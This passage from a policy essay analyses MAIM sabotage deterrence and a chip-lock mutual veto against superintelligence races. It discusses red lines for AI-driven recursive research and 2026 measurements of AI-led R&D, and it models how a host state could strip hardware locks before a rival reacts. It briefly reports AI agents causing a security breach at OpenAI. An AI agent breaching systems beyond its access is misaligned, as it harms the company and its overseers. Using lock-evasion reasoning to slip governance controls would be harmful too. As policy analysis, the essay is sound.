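MAIM relies on preemption, whereas nuclear retaliation can wait until an enemy has attacked. A state that waits until its rival has superintelligence may no longer be able to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

This difference answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence, and that the victim of an attack may not know who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither matters much if the aim is to prevent the project from succeeding, because a ruined training run is useless to its owner regardless of who ruined it.

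The Iranian comparison is imperfect, however, because Iran could not attack American nuclear sites the way the United States could attack Iran's. China and the United States could each attack the other's data centres, so a government considering a first strike would have to consider the risk to its own.

Preemption also makes it less clear who the aggressor is. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for total dominance, and regard the threat of sabotage as self-defence. They concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, but they expect attitudes to change once security experts understand the danger. Until then, a state that attacked a foreign company's data centre would have trouble persuading others that it was defending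 itself.

Above all, preemption requires a government to predict what a project will become, whereas retaliation responds to something that has already happened. If the prediction is wrong, the government has attacked a harmless project. MAIM therefore needs a much better trigger than nuclear retaliation does.

### The escalation ladder

The ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose has five rungs.

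| Rung | What the state does | What its rival can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the project is and how far it has got | Usually nothing, unless it catches the spies |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly slows or spoils the work | That something has gone wrong, but perhaps not that anyone caused it |
| Overt cyberattack | Disables the project's computers or the systems that support them, without hiding that it was an attack | That another state objects and is able to interfere |
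| Physical attack | Damages or destroys the project's facilities | That the attacker is prepared to risk a war |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | That the dispute has spread beyond the project |

Starting on a low rung gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough. Abecassis thinks a gradual climb could also help convince a sceptical rival of the attacker's resolve. The lower rungs work by denial, while the top one works by punishment, because an attack on a port or a power grid does not affect the AI model itself.

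The lower rungs have a drawback that Hendrycks and Khoja do not address. They say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it, and that early escalations can send a message when other communication has failed. But training runs often go wrong without sabotage. If the developers blame a ruined run on a software fault, the attacker has wasted their time and money without telling them anything. To send a message, the attacker has to let the rival know that the failure was deliberate, and so loses much of the safety of acting in secret.

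Hendrycks and Khoja also consider a rival that races regardless of the consequences. They think the ladder would still help, because the rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If the rival kept building defences and refusing to negotiate, other states would have strong evidence of its intentions and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". They don't say what these steps are, but the milder rungs would already have failed by then.

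### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. A government can do this in general terms. If it revealed exactly how it would disable a data centre, the rival would fix the weakness.

MAIM's proponents also want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival would see as drastic escalation, such as moving a whole project into a bunker. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed the same logic, limiting missile defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other. But AI companies also have to protect themselves from thieves, criminals and now their own software. After the July breach, OpenAI hardened its research environments and moved work on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, into more secure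 ones. MAIM's proponents might well accept these safety measures, but Chinese intelligence could still find the project harder to observe and disrupt.

Building data centres far from cities would mean fewer deaths in a physical attack, but it might also make governments more willing to carry out a threat to attack. A government that would never bomb a building in a crowded suburb might consider bombing one in a desert.

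The two remaining measures are inspections and separating threatening projects from ordinary AI services. Through inspections, a state could learn what its rival was doing without relying entirely on spies. Separation would spare data centres used only to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept such measures.

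Abecassis finds this circular. To make a credible threat, a state must be able to see when its rival crosses the red line. It would need inspections to see this, but it hopes to get those inspections by making the threat. As a way out, he suggests threatening other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival agrees to inspections. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja's version is not strictly circular because it starts with espionage, which needs no permission, but it works only if spies can see enough to make the first threats credible.

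Separating dangerous projects from ordinary services is difficult because the same chips can run both. OpenAI's account shows how quickly a company can reassign them. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2 per cent. An inspector who had classified the chips by purpose at the start of August would have needed to reclassify them a week later.

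### Intelligence recursion as the red line

*Superintelligence Strategy* names intelligence recursion as an activity worth deterring. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people, and say disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI on their own. In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks describes a fleet of thousands and expects a recursion to take months, long enough for a rival to detect and disrupt it.

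Abecassis objects that it could go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Even if it didn't, he thinks a state that waited until a rival had deployed such systems would be reacting at the last possible moment. An acceptable use, such as AI that writes software on its own, might be very close to a decisive military advantage. A rival could also approach the line by salami slicing, taking steps so small that none seems to justify an attack.

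Moving the line back to the development of AI capable of such research would create other problems. Developers make models better at programming for ordinary commercial reasons, and the same improvement makes the models better at AI research. Developers often can't predict how good the next model will be, and after training they can extend its abilities by connecting it to software tools or letting it work in several steps. A foreign government that learns about a model through spies will find it even harder to judge what the model can do.

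Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. But the time available to stop a recursion is shorter than the recursion itself. Suppose the recursion takes six months, and the rival needs two months to notice, one to decide and half a month to act. The rival then has two and a half months to spare. If the recursion takes three months, the response comes two weeks too late. A late attack also achieves less, since any better training methods the AI has already discovered may survive the destruction of the chips.

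Hendrycks and Khoja accept that recursion may be too close to superintelligence to be a usable line. If so, they say, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. This fallback is reasonable, but it depends on inspections that MAIM has not yet produced.

They also reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise apply laws that require people to act "reasonably". Ambiguity can also discourage salami slicing, because a state that knows exactly where the limit is can safely do anything short of it.

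These examples fit AI research only loosely. The grid may have survived for many reasons besides deterrence. A blackout also happens at a definite time, and everyone affected notices it. Courts can settle what "reasonable" means in a particular case, but no court has authority over the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks) would be too vague to deter anyone, and they want continuing talks about how each state would respond to specific developments. The two governments could use the dialogue announced in September 2026 for such talks.

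### The red line and the evidence of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of how much of their own research AI was doing. These measurements are the best available test of whether anyone could tell when a company had crossed the line that would trigger sabotage.

Anthropic uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale has six levels, starting at AL0, where AI plays no part. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the highest level, AL5, as AI that could identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

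The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at the "leads" level rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at "collaborates" or above. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured.

To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It grouped them under 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI shared each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

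OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That ratio counts running time, so running more agents would raise it even if they achieved nothing.

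OpenAI's figures on human involvement are more informative about autonomy. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the agents' output. The company's next goal, for March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher", which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI still intends it to work under human supervision, so even this system might not be "fully autonomous".

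According to the companies themselves, neither had crossed the red line. But part of Hendrycks's description already applied. He spoke of a fleet of thousands, and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The missing element was full autonomy, which satellite images can't show. A company could also technically stay below the line by having someone click to approve each new model.

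Waiting for full autonomy may mean waiting too long. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that assesses AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. A formula known to engineers as Amdahl's law shows when this matters. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

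1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

| Share of the work done by AI | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

If AI works ten times faster than people, removing them from the last 1 per cent of the work makes little difference, so nearly all of the acceleration will have happened before a rival that waits for full autonomy acts. If AI works a thousand times faster, automating the last 1 per cent makes research eleven times faster, and full autonomy would be a turning point, as Hendrycks and Khoja assume. This calculation leaves out shortages of compute, which would slow research in both cases. The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

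METR later spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying the acceleration and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express quotes the main ones in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People remained in control of the research, but METR saw some signs that AI working fully autonomously would soon contribute more.

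Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity gains, and METR's May review had warned that such surveys rarely produce reliable answers. Even if the answers were accurate, bottlenecks elsewhere could explain why models were improving only about twice as fast.

Anthropic's attempt to say which side of a threshold it was on shows how hard it is to judge a gradual rise. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same report and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review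 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had also passed the point its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

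These people had access to internal data and no intention of attacking anyone, yet they could not agree on whether the company had crossed a threshold it had set itself. A foreign government would have less information and be more inclined to assume the worst. Nothing in particular happens when a speed-up rises from 1.97 to 2.03, so a government that wanted to act would have no obvious moment to do so, and its rival could always claim that nothing had changed since the previous week.

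Outsiders can't make up for this by testing the models that companies release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks don't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. Some of the acceleration METR found involved models that Anthropic had not released, including three whose training ended between July and October.

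METR's readers didn't see much of that evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the material that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. This complicates MAIM, because the information that would best reassure a rival about a project could also help the rival catch up.

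Still, the published figures gave foreign governments more information than they would otherwise have had. IT之家 reported the 26 per cent figure in Chinese within hours. But the figures cover only American companies, and the US government would need similar evidence about Chinese developers before it could apply the same red line to them.

### Recursion compared with a FLOP threshold

A FLOP threshold is much more precise. Anyone who knows the size of a training run can tell whether it exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP, and engineers don't need to agree on what counts as human involvement. But without the owner's cooperation, a rival has to estimate the size. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview at around 10²⁷ FLOP, but describes this as speculation based on the company's total supply of compute and reports finding no reliable figures for recent models.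 A spy who counted every chip in a data centre would still need to know how efficiently the chips ran and how many of them worked on the same model. The chips could report the total under a mutual veto, but a state using FLOP as a trigger for sabotage would have to rely on an estimate.

The warning time depends on where the states set the threshold. The Californian cluster would need 289 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but less than three days to reach 10²⁵. A rival could also watch the data centre being built before the run began. Abecassis favours thresholds at early stages like this, either when advanced chips are manufactured or when compute is concentrated in data centres. These are easier to monitor, but he accepts that they would delay some of AI's benefits.

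Nobody knows how much warning there would be before a recursion. Anthropic's two readings of the share of work that Claude leads fit very different forecasts, even if February's "less than 1 per cent" is treated as exactly 1. If the share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100 per cent in early 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then steep, the odds of a task being AI-led rise about 35-fold every six months, and the share passes 90 per cent by February 2027. Even with a share of 100 per cent at this level, people would still supervise all the work, and nobody knows how long the step from there to AL5 would take.

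Recursion is more relevant than FLOP, which measure only the size of a calculation, because it describes the process that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Compute could have kept growing at its usual rate while the models improved nearly twice as fast, and a rival that watched only the size of training runs would have missed the change. A threshold for single runs also excludes the computing power that agents use to write code and run thousands of smaller experiments, though much of a recursion would consist of that work.

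A state could use the two lines for different purposes. Large concentrations of compute are visible early, so the state could respond to them by asking questions or demanding an inspection, and resort to sabotage only if it had evidence that AI was doing research without people. The rival could then try to show that a large data centre was serving customers. But somebody would still have to decide how much human supervision is enough, and the evidence from Anthropic suggests that even inspectors with good access might disagree about that.

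## Whether the threats and promises would be believed

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on exactly which AI projects were intolerable, a threat by one government to sabotage such a project would restrain the other only if the other expected the sabotage to happen and to succeed. A mutual veto similarly requires each state to believe that the locks on its rival's chips will hold and that the rival will use its own key as agreed.

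### The potential racer's choice

Take a government that is deciding whether to race for superintelligence while its rival threatens to stop it. Set the value of abstaining at zero. Success would gain the government *G*. If the rival stops the project, the government ends up worse off by *L* than if it had abstained. Let *p* be the chance, in the racing government's own estimate, that the rival stops it. On average, racing is worth

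(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

A government that goes by averages abstains only if this is negative, which means that

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 100 and *L* = 25, *p* must exceed 0.8, so a rival that could stop the project three times out of four would not deter it. With *L* = 0, *p* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, because any chance of success makes the race worth entering when failure brings no extra loss.

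Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND in effect make this objection. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its own AI development suffers about the same loss as the victim of an attack, "loss of the program", so it might as well continue and risk being attacked.

In practice *L* is unlikely to be exactly zero. A state that abstains early keeps its money, and one that abstains late can still use its chips for other work. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, the 100,000 chips in the Californian example would cost about $3 billion. But that is very little to a government that thinks it is competing for control of the world.

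Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would still face hardening costs, delay and further escalation, which implies that *L* is larger than it looks. Further escalation clearly raises *L*. Hardening also raises it, because the racer pays for hardening whether the project succeeds or fails. If hardening costs 10, *G* falls to 90, *L* rises to 35, and the required *p* drops from 0.8 to 0.72. But hardening is meant to reduce the actual *p*. If it cuts the chance of being stopped from 0.85 to 0.65, the threat no longer deters the racer.

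Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, thinks sabotage would delay a project without ending it, since developers can return to an earlier saved copy. *L* could then even be negative, because if a late success is still worth 40, the victim of sabotage is better off than a state that never tried. Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to include wider punishment, which is more dangerous. He also sees hope in the fact that governments often dislike risk, which the formula leaves out. They might refuse a gamble with a good average result if it would probably waste a huge investment or start a larger conflict. But leaders who fear subjugation may accept risks they would normally refuse.

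| Case | *G* | *L* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Failure costs nothing extra | 100 | 0 | 1 (impossible) |
| Sabotage only delays a success still worth 40 | 100 | −40 | 1.67 (impossible) |
| Hardening costs 10 | 90 | 35 | 0.72 |
| Escalation adds 75 to the loss | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Abstaining becomes worth 30 more | 70 | 55 | 0.56 |

The last row is the most useful for comparing the two schemes. Because *G* and *L* both measure the distance from abstaining, anything that makes abstaining more attractive reduces one and increases the other. A believable promise that the rival will also hold back could therefore do nearly as much as a much harsher punishment. Similarly, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects the United States to be more willing to back down if China limits its own AI development in return, and to escalate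 if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead.

Nobody can measure *G*, and people disagree widely about it. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not let a state disarm or conquer a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right and governments agree, a racer has less to gain and is easier to deter, but its rival also has less to fear and so less reason to carry out the threat.

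### Whether a state would carry out the threat

The threatening state has a calculation of its own. Let *D* be the harm it expects if a dangerous project succeeds, *r* the chance that the project really is dangerous, *s* the chance that an attack stops it, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile only if

*r* × *s* × *D* > *C*.

If a state's spies think there is an even chance that the project is dangerous, and its generals think they have a 40 per cent chance of stopping it, sabotage is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous project (*D*) is more than five times the expected harm from the sabotage (*C*). Few harms are that large once *C* includes a real risk of nuclear war.

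Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a state could be confident about any of these terms. They list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. In their view, AI clearly lacks four of them: an unmistakable trigger, a visible attack, a known attacker, and a shared understanding of what will follow. They are unsure about the other three: surviving means of retaliation, successful retaliation, and continued control of the weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that preemption needs neither retaliation nor attribution. This answers part of the list, but it doesn't help a state that can't see its rival's project clearly or isn't sure it could stop the project.

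Wildeford and Delaney's biggest worry about credibility is that the target could deter the sabotage. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and a missile strike on a data centre would be more dangerous than a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite such American warnings as an example of deterrence that worked without a precise red line. The example also counts against them, because if fear of a nuclear response keeps China from attacking the American power grid, it may also keep China from attacking American data centres, some of which depend on that grid.

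Small attacks carry less risk. Mueller, in his own chapter of Kreps and colleagues, thinks there must be a threshold below which a limited or ambiguous attack has little or no chance of provoking a nuclear response, although neither side can be sure where it is. He also points out that a state that would lose almost nothing by attacking has little reason not to try, even if the chance of success is tiny. This makes the lowest steps of MAIM's escalation ladder easy to believe. Each state can expect its rival to spy and to attempt some covert sabotage, because the rival would lose little by trying. But these measures are also the most likely to cause only a delay. A strike that destroyed the data centre would do more damage, so it is harder to believe that anyone would order one.

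Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a fair objection to any plan to end a rival's AI industry. But as long as frontier training runs stay concentrated in a few large data centres, an attacker may need to disable only one site, or its power supply, to interrupt a run.

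AI infrastructure may not stay concentrated. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden it so that nobody could launch a successful first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which Washington would also commit in advance to massive retaliation and make its progress hard to judge from outside. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear coordination. This option would raise *C* for China, lower *s* and make *r* more uncertain.

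A state also needs a reason to attack. The newsletter Import AI quotes a RAND study that finds preventive attack most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. In Mazarr's reading of Chinese official opinion, most experts there see a more gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to follow close behind and copy. It might also doubt that Washington could control or use an AI built by a private company.

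Theft could serve that purpose better than sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States and think it could very probably steal a model if it wanted to. A commenter on their essay defends MAIM by counting theft as a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the rivals. This stretches the term too far, because theft leaves the original project running. It also puts a second copy of the model in the world, which makes things worse for anyone afraid of losing control of it.

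It is also hard to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge, and the arguments over Anthropic's figures in 2026 support that. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments would need to be very confident that the danger is real, because people regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Delaney notes, however, that such attitudes can change quickly.

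A state may not be believed even when it means its threat. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so Washington might mistake a serious one for a bluff. Mueller says American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to enforce their own red lines over the past decade. Escalating gradually might not settle the doubt, because the early steps require little sacrifice and a bluffing state could take them too.

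Delaney has put rough numbers on the whole argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would act and delay American development by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The three estimates are one researcher's judgements, and changing them moves the result considerably. Raising each by ten points gives 39 per cent, while lowering each by ten gives 15.

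### AI on both sides of a cyberattack

Cyberattack is the form of sabotage that AI is changing fastest. The breach that AI agents caused at OpenAI in July 2026, and the company's concern about Astra's cyber capabilities, make it more plausible that a state with good AI could get into a rival's training systems. This evidence is only indirect, because agents that a company runs on its own machines probably start with access that a foreign attacker would first have to gain.

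The same skill helps the defender. An attacker looks for a flaw in order to use it, and a defender looks for the same flaw in order to fix it. Suppose that a data centre's software has 50 serious flaws, the attacker finds each with probability *a*, and the defender fixes each in time with probability *d*. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

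1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))⁵⁰.

If the attacker finds a tenth of the flaws and the defender fixes half, the attacker has a 92 per cent chance of getting in. If both sides then get much better AI, so that the attacker finds half of the flaws and the defender fixes 95 per cent, that chance falls to 72 per cent. If the defender fixes 99 per cent, it falls to 22 per cent. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the few flaws that remain, and an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has fixed 95 per cent or 99 per cent.

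Defenders can read their own source code, test their systems without hiding, and switch off anything that looks suspicious. But they also have to repair old equipment without interrupting a run that costs millions of dollars a day, while an attacker can choose when to strike. In a race to superintelligence, the developer that a rival wants to stop may also have the best AI for finding flaws. China's threat of a cyberattack could then be weakest against the American project it fears most, unless China had stolen the model.

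Deterrence is also harder because a planned cyberattack must be kept secret. A country can prove that it has nuclear weapons by testing one, but it may be unable to prove that it has an effective cyberattack ready. The *p* in the racer's calculation is the racer's own estimate, so an attack that the racer doesn't know about has no deterrent effect.

Deception might partly make up for this. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or just claim to have done so, leaving the United States unable to trust its own model for military work. If believed, the claim would reduce the value of winning without stopping the run. But the developer would search for the code, and a few false claims would make people ignore the next one.

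### The record of preventive attacks

No state is known to have attacked another's AI project to stop it from reaching superintelligence. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes.

| Attack | Estimated delay | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | No agreed figure | Iraq lost the reactor and built up a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War |
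| Israeli air strike on a suspected Syrian reactor, 2007 | No agreed figure | Syria is not known to have rebuilt it |
| Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 | From very little to about two years | Iran replaced the machines and later expanded enrichment |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | From a few months to about two years | Inspectors could not verify what had become of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium |

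The high estimate of the delay caused by Stuxnet came from inside the Obama administration, which had an interest in the operation's success. Sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, suggested that the strikes of June 2025 had set Iran's programme back by months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards said one to two years. Three months after the strikes, Hendrycks and Khoja still described American preemption of the programme as "ongoing", which suggests they did not consider it finished.

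Deterrence had failed in all these cases, because the governments had gone ahead with their programmes despite the danger of attack. Sabotage could still obstruct a programme, as it seems to have done in Syria. But in Iraq it gave the government a reason to hide its work, and in Iran it left inspectors knowing less than before. A state that strikes a data centre could likewise find the next project harder to detect.

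States sometimes carry out such threats, as the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran show. But those countries had no nuclear weapons, so the attacks are much weaker evidence of whether the United States and China would attack each other. War can weaken the fear of attacking a nuclear power, as Ukraine showed when it struck military sites inside Russia. Delaney therefore thinks that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

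Delays also matter more in AI than they did in Iran's nuclear programme, so sabotage can be effective without ending a project. Abecassis cites an estimate that Stuxnet hit only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 per cent of the Californian cluster at the start of its run, and the other chips carried on at the same rate, the run would take 325 days instead of 289. Iran could absorb a loss on that scale in a programme lasting decades. In AI, where the two countries may be six months apart, losing 36 days would use up a fifth of the leader's advantage, and a two-year delay of the kind claimed for Iran would more than erase it. Whether a delay restrains the race depends on what the saboteur does with the time, because a saboteur that used it to overtake its victim would pose the same danger itself.

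### Whether the host could remove the lock

A mutual veto needs no attack, but it has a similar weakness. The host state has the chips, the building and the guards. If Washington decides to finish a run that Beijing has refused, it can order engineers to remove the locks. The veto binds only if

time to remove the locks > time to detect the removal + time to answer it,

with both sides of the comparison counted from the moment the engineers begin.

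Suppose a technician needs two hours to free one chip. Freeing all 100,000 chips would then take 200,000 hours of work, or 50 days for 500 technicians working eight hours a day. If Beijing notices after ten days and needs 30 more to respond effectively, the lock holds long enough. With 1,000 technicians, the job would take 25 days, and all the chips would be free before Beijing could respond effectively.

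These figures are invented, but they help to separate the difficulty of finding a way past the enclosure from the difficulty of using it on a whole data centre. Finding a method might take a well-funded laboratory several years, but it could do that work in secret on a few devices, perhaps before the agreement came into force, so those years would give the rival no warning. The rival's warning time therefore depends on how long it takes to apply a known method to the whole data centre.

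Destructive safeguards would help. If 30 per cent of the devices wrecked their own chips during removal, the company would have 70,000 working chips left. A run that Beijing had stopped after 250 days, with 39 still to go, would then need another 56 days. Since removing the devices would take 50 days, Beijing would have 106 days before the model was finished. If Beijing refused at the start of the run, it would have well over a year. The veto is therefore most reliable early in a run, when the governments know least about what the model will be able to do.

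How the rival would detect the removal depends on whether inspectors are at the site. Inspectors would see hundreds of technicians opening machines, so the host would probably expel the inspectors first, which would warn the rival. Without inspectors, the rival could watch for missing routine reports, since devices that have erased their keys can no longer sign them. Weekly reports would reveal the removal within about a week. The hardware would need an added reporting function, because a licence delivered on a storage device gives the rival no information about the chips it unlocks. The host could also blame the first missing reports on ordinary breakdowns.

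### What would make the host keep the lock

A treaty can establish that removing a lock is a breach, which spares the two sides an argument about how dangerous the model is, but it cannot physically stop a government that holds the chips. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach of a two-party treaty also lets the other party suspend its own obligations. If the United States broke the locks in California, China could lawfully unlock its own chips. The United States would then lose its veto over Chinese runs whether or not its own run succeeded, so it should weigh that loss before breaking the locks. National laws could also make it a crime for companies and engineers to train without a licence. This would discourage a company acting alone, but a government that had ordered the locks removed could decline to prosecute.

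Cutting off chip supply would punish a breach more slowly. A data centre that already has its chips can finish a run of several months without new ones, but its owner will fall behind as the hardware ages and better generations appear. An agreement that relied on supply alone would also restrain China more than the United States, because Washington and its partners could do far more damage to Chinese supplies than Beijing could do in return. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has most of them made in Taiwan, on production lines that use Dutch machines. China's strongest counter-threat would be to restrict the rare earths and other materials that electronics makers need.

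Force works fast enough to stop a training run, which is why the MIRI draft keeps the threat of it as a last resort. But the threat revives every doubt about whether a state would risk war over a data centre. Those doubts are somewhat smaller under a mutual veto, because a broken lock is a definite event with a date and the rival already knows from the chip register where the machines are. Still, a broken lock proves only that the host wants to compute without permission. Beijing would still have to judge whether the resulting model was dangerous enough to justify an attack.

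The racer's inequality also applies to breaking a lock, where *p* is now the chance that the rival detects this and stops the run in time. Legal consequences and lost supplies increase the racer's losses from a breach, and a credible threat of force raises *p*.

### Whether a key holder would follow the agreed criteria

Even if the lock is sound and everyone expects a breach to have serious consequences, the Californian company must believe that it will get its licence if it meets the conditions. A threat restrains people only if they expect compliance to spare them. If Beijing would refuse every American run regardless, the company gains nothing by making an honest declaration.

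This can be added to the earlier figures. Let an approved run be worth 60 to the United States, and let *a* be the chance that Beijing approves a run that meets the criteria. Complying is then worth 60*a*, and the veto holds against a breakout if

*p* > (100 − 60*a*)/125.

*p* must exceed 0.37 if Beijing approves 90 per cent of eligible runs, 0.66 if it approves 30 per cent, and the original 0.8 if it approves none. An unreliable key holder therefore makes the lock harder to enforce, even if the hardware is unchanged. MAIM has the same difficulty. A state that does not cross the red line has to believe that its rival will leave its projects alone, which is hard when covert sabotage is cheap.

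Beijing would have many reasons besides safety to refuse an American licence. If a mutual veto had been in force during the November dispute over chip controls, refusing to renew a licence would have been an obvious countermeasure. Washington could use its veto in the same way during a trade dispute. Short licences increase the temptation because they give each government a new chance to refuse every few days.

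Approvals can also be dishonest. A government might approve a dangerous run in exchange for a tariff cut, or because it planned to steal the finished model. Its own public, and other countries that had relied on its veto, could then no longer count on it to block dangerous runs.

Precise criteria make abuse easier to notice. If the rule is that a declared run must stay below 10²⁷ FLOP and the processors certify that it does, a government that refuses the run needs some other reason. A rule that the model must be safe makes it much easier to pass off an abusive refusal as a safety concern. The dispute between METR and Anthropic over a threshold for AI research shows that well-informed people can disagree in good faith, so it might be hard to tell an honest refusal on such grounds from a pretext. The two governments could require written reasons and put disputed cases to a technical panel,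 but if the panel could overrule a refusal, neither government would have a full veto.

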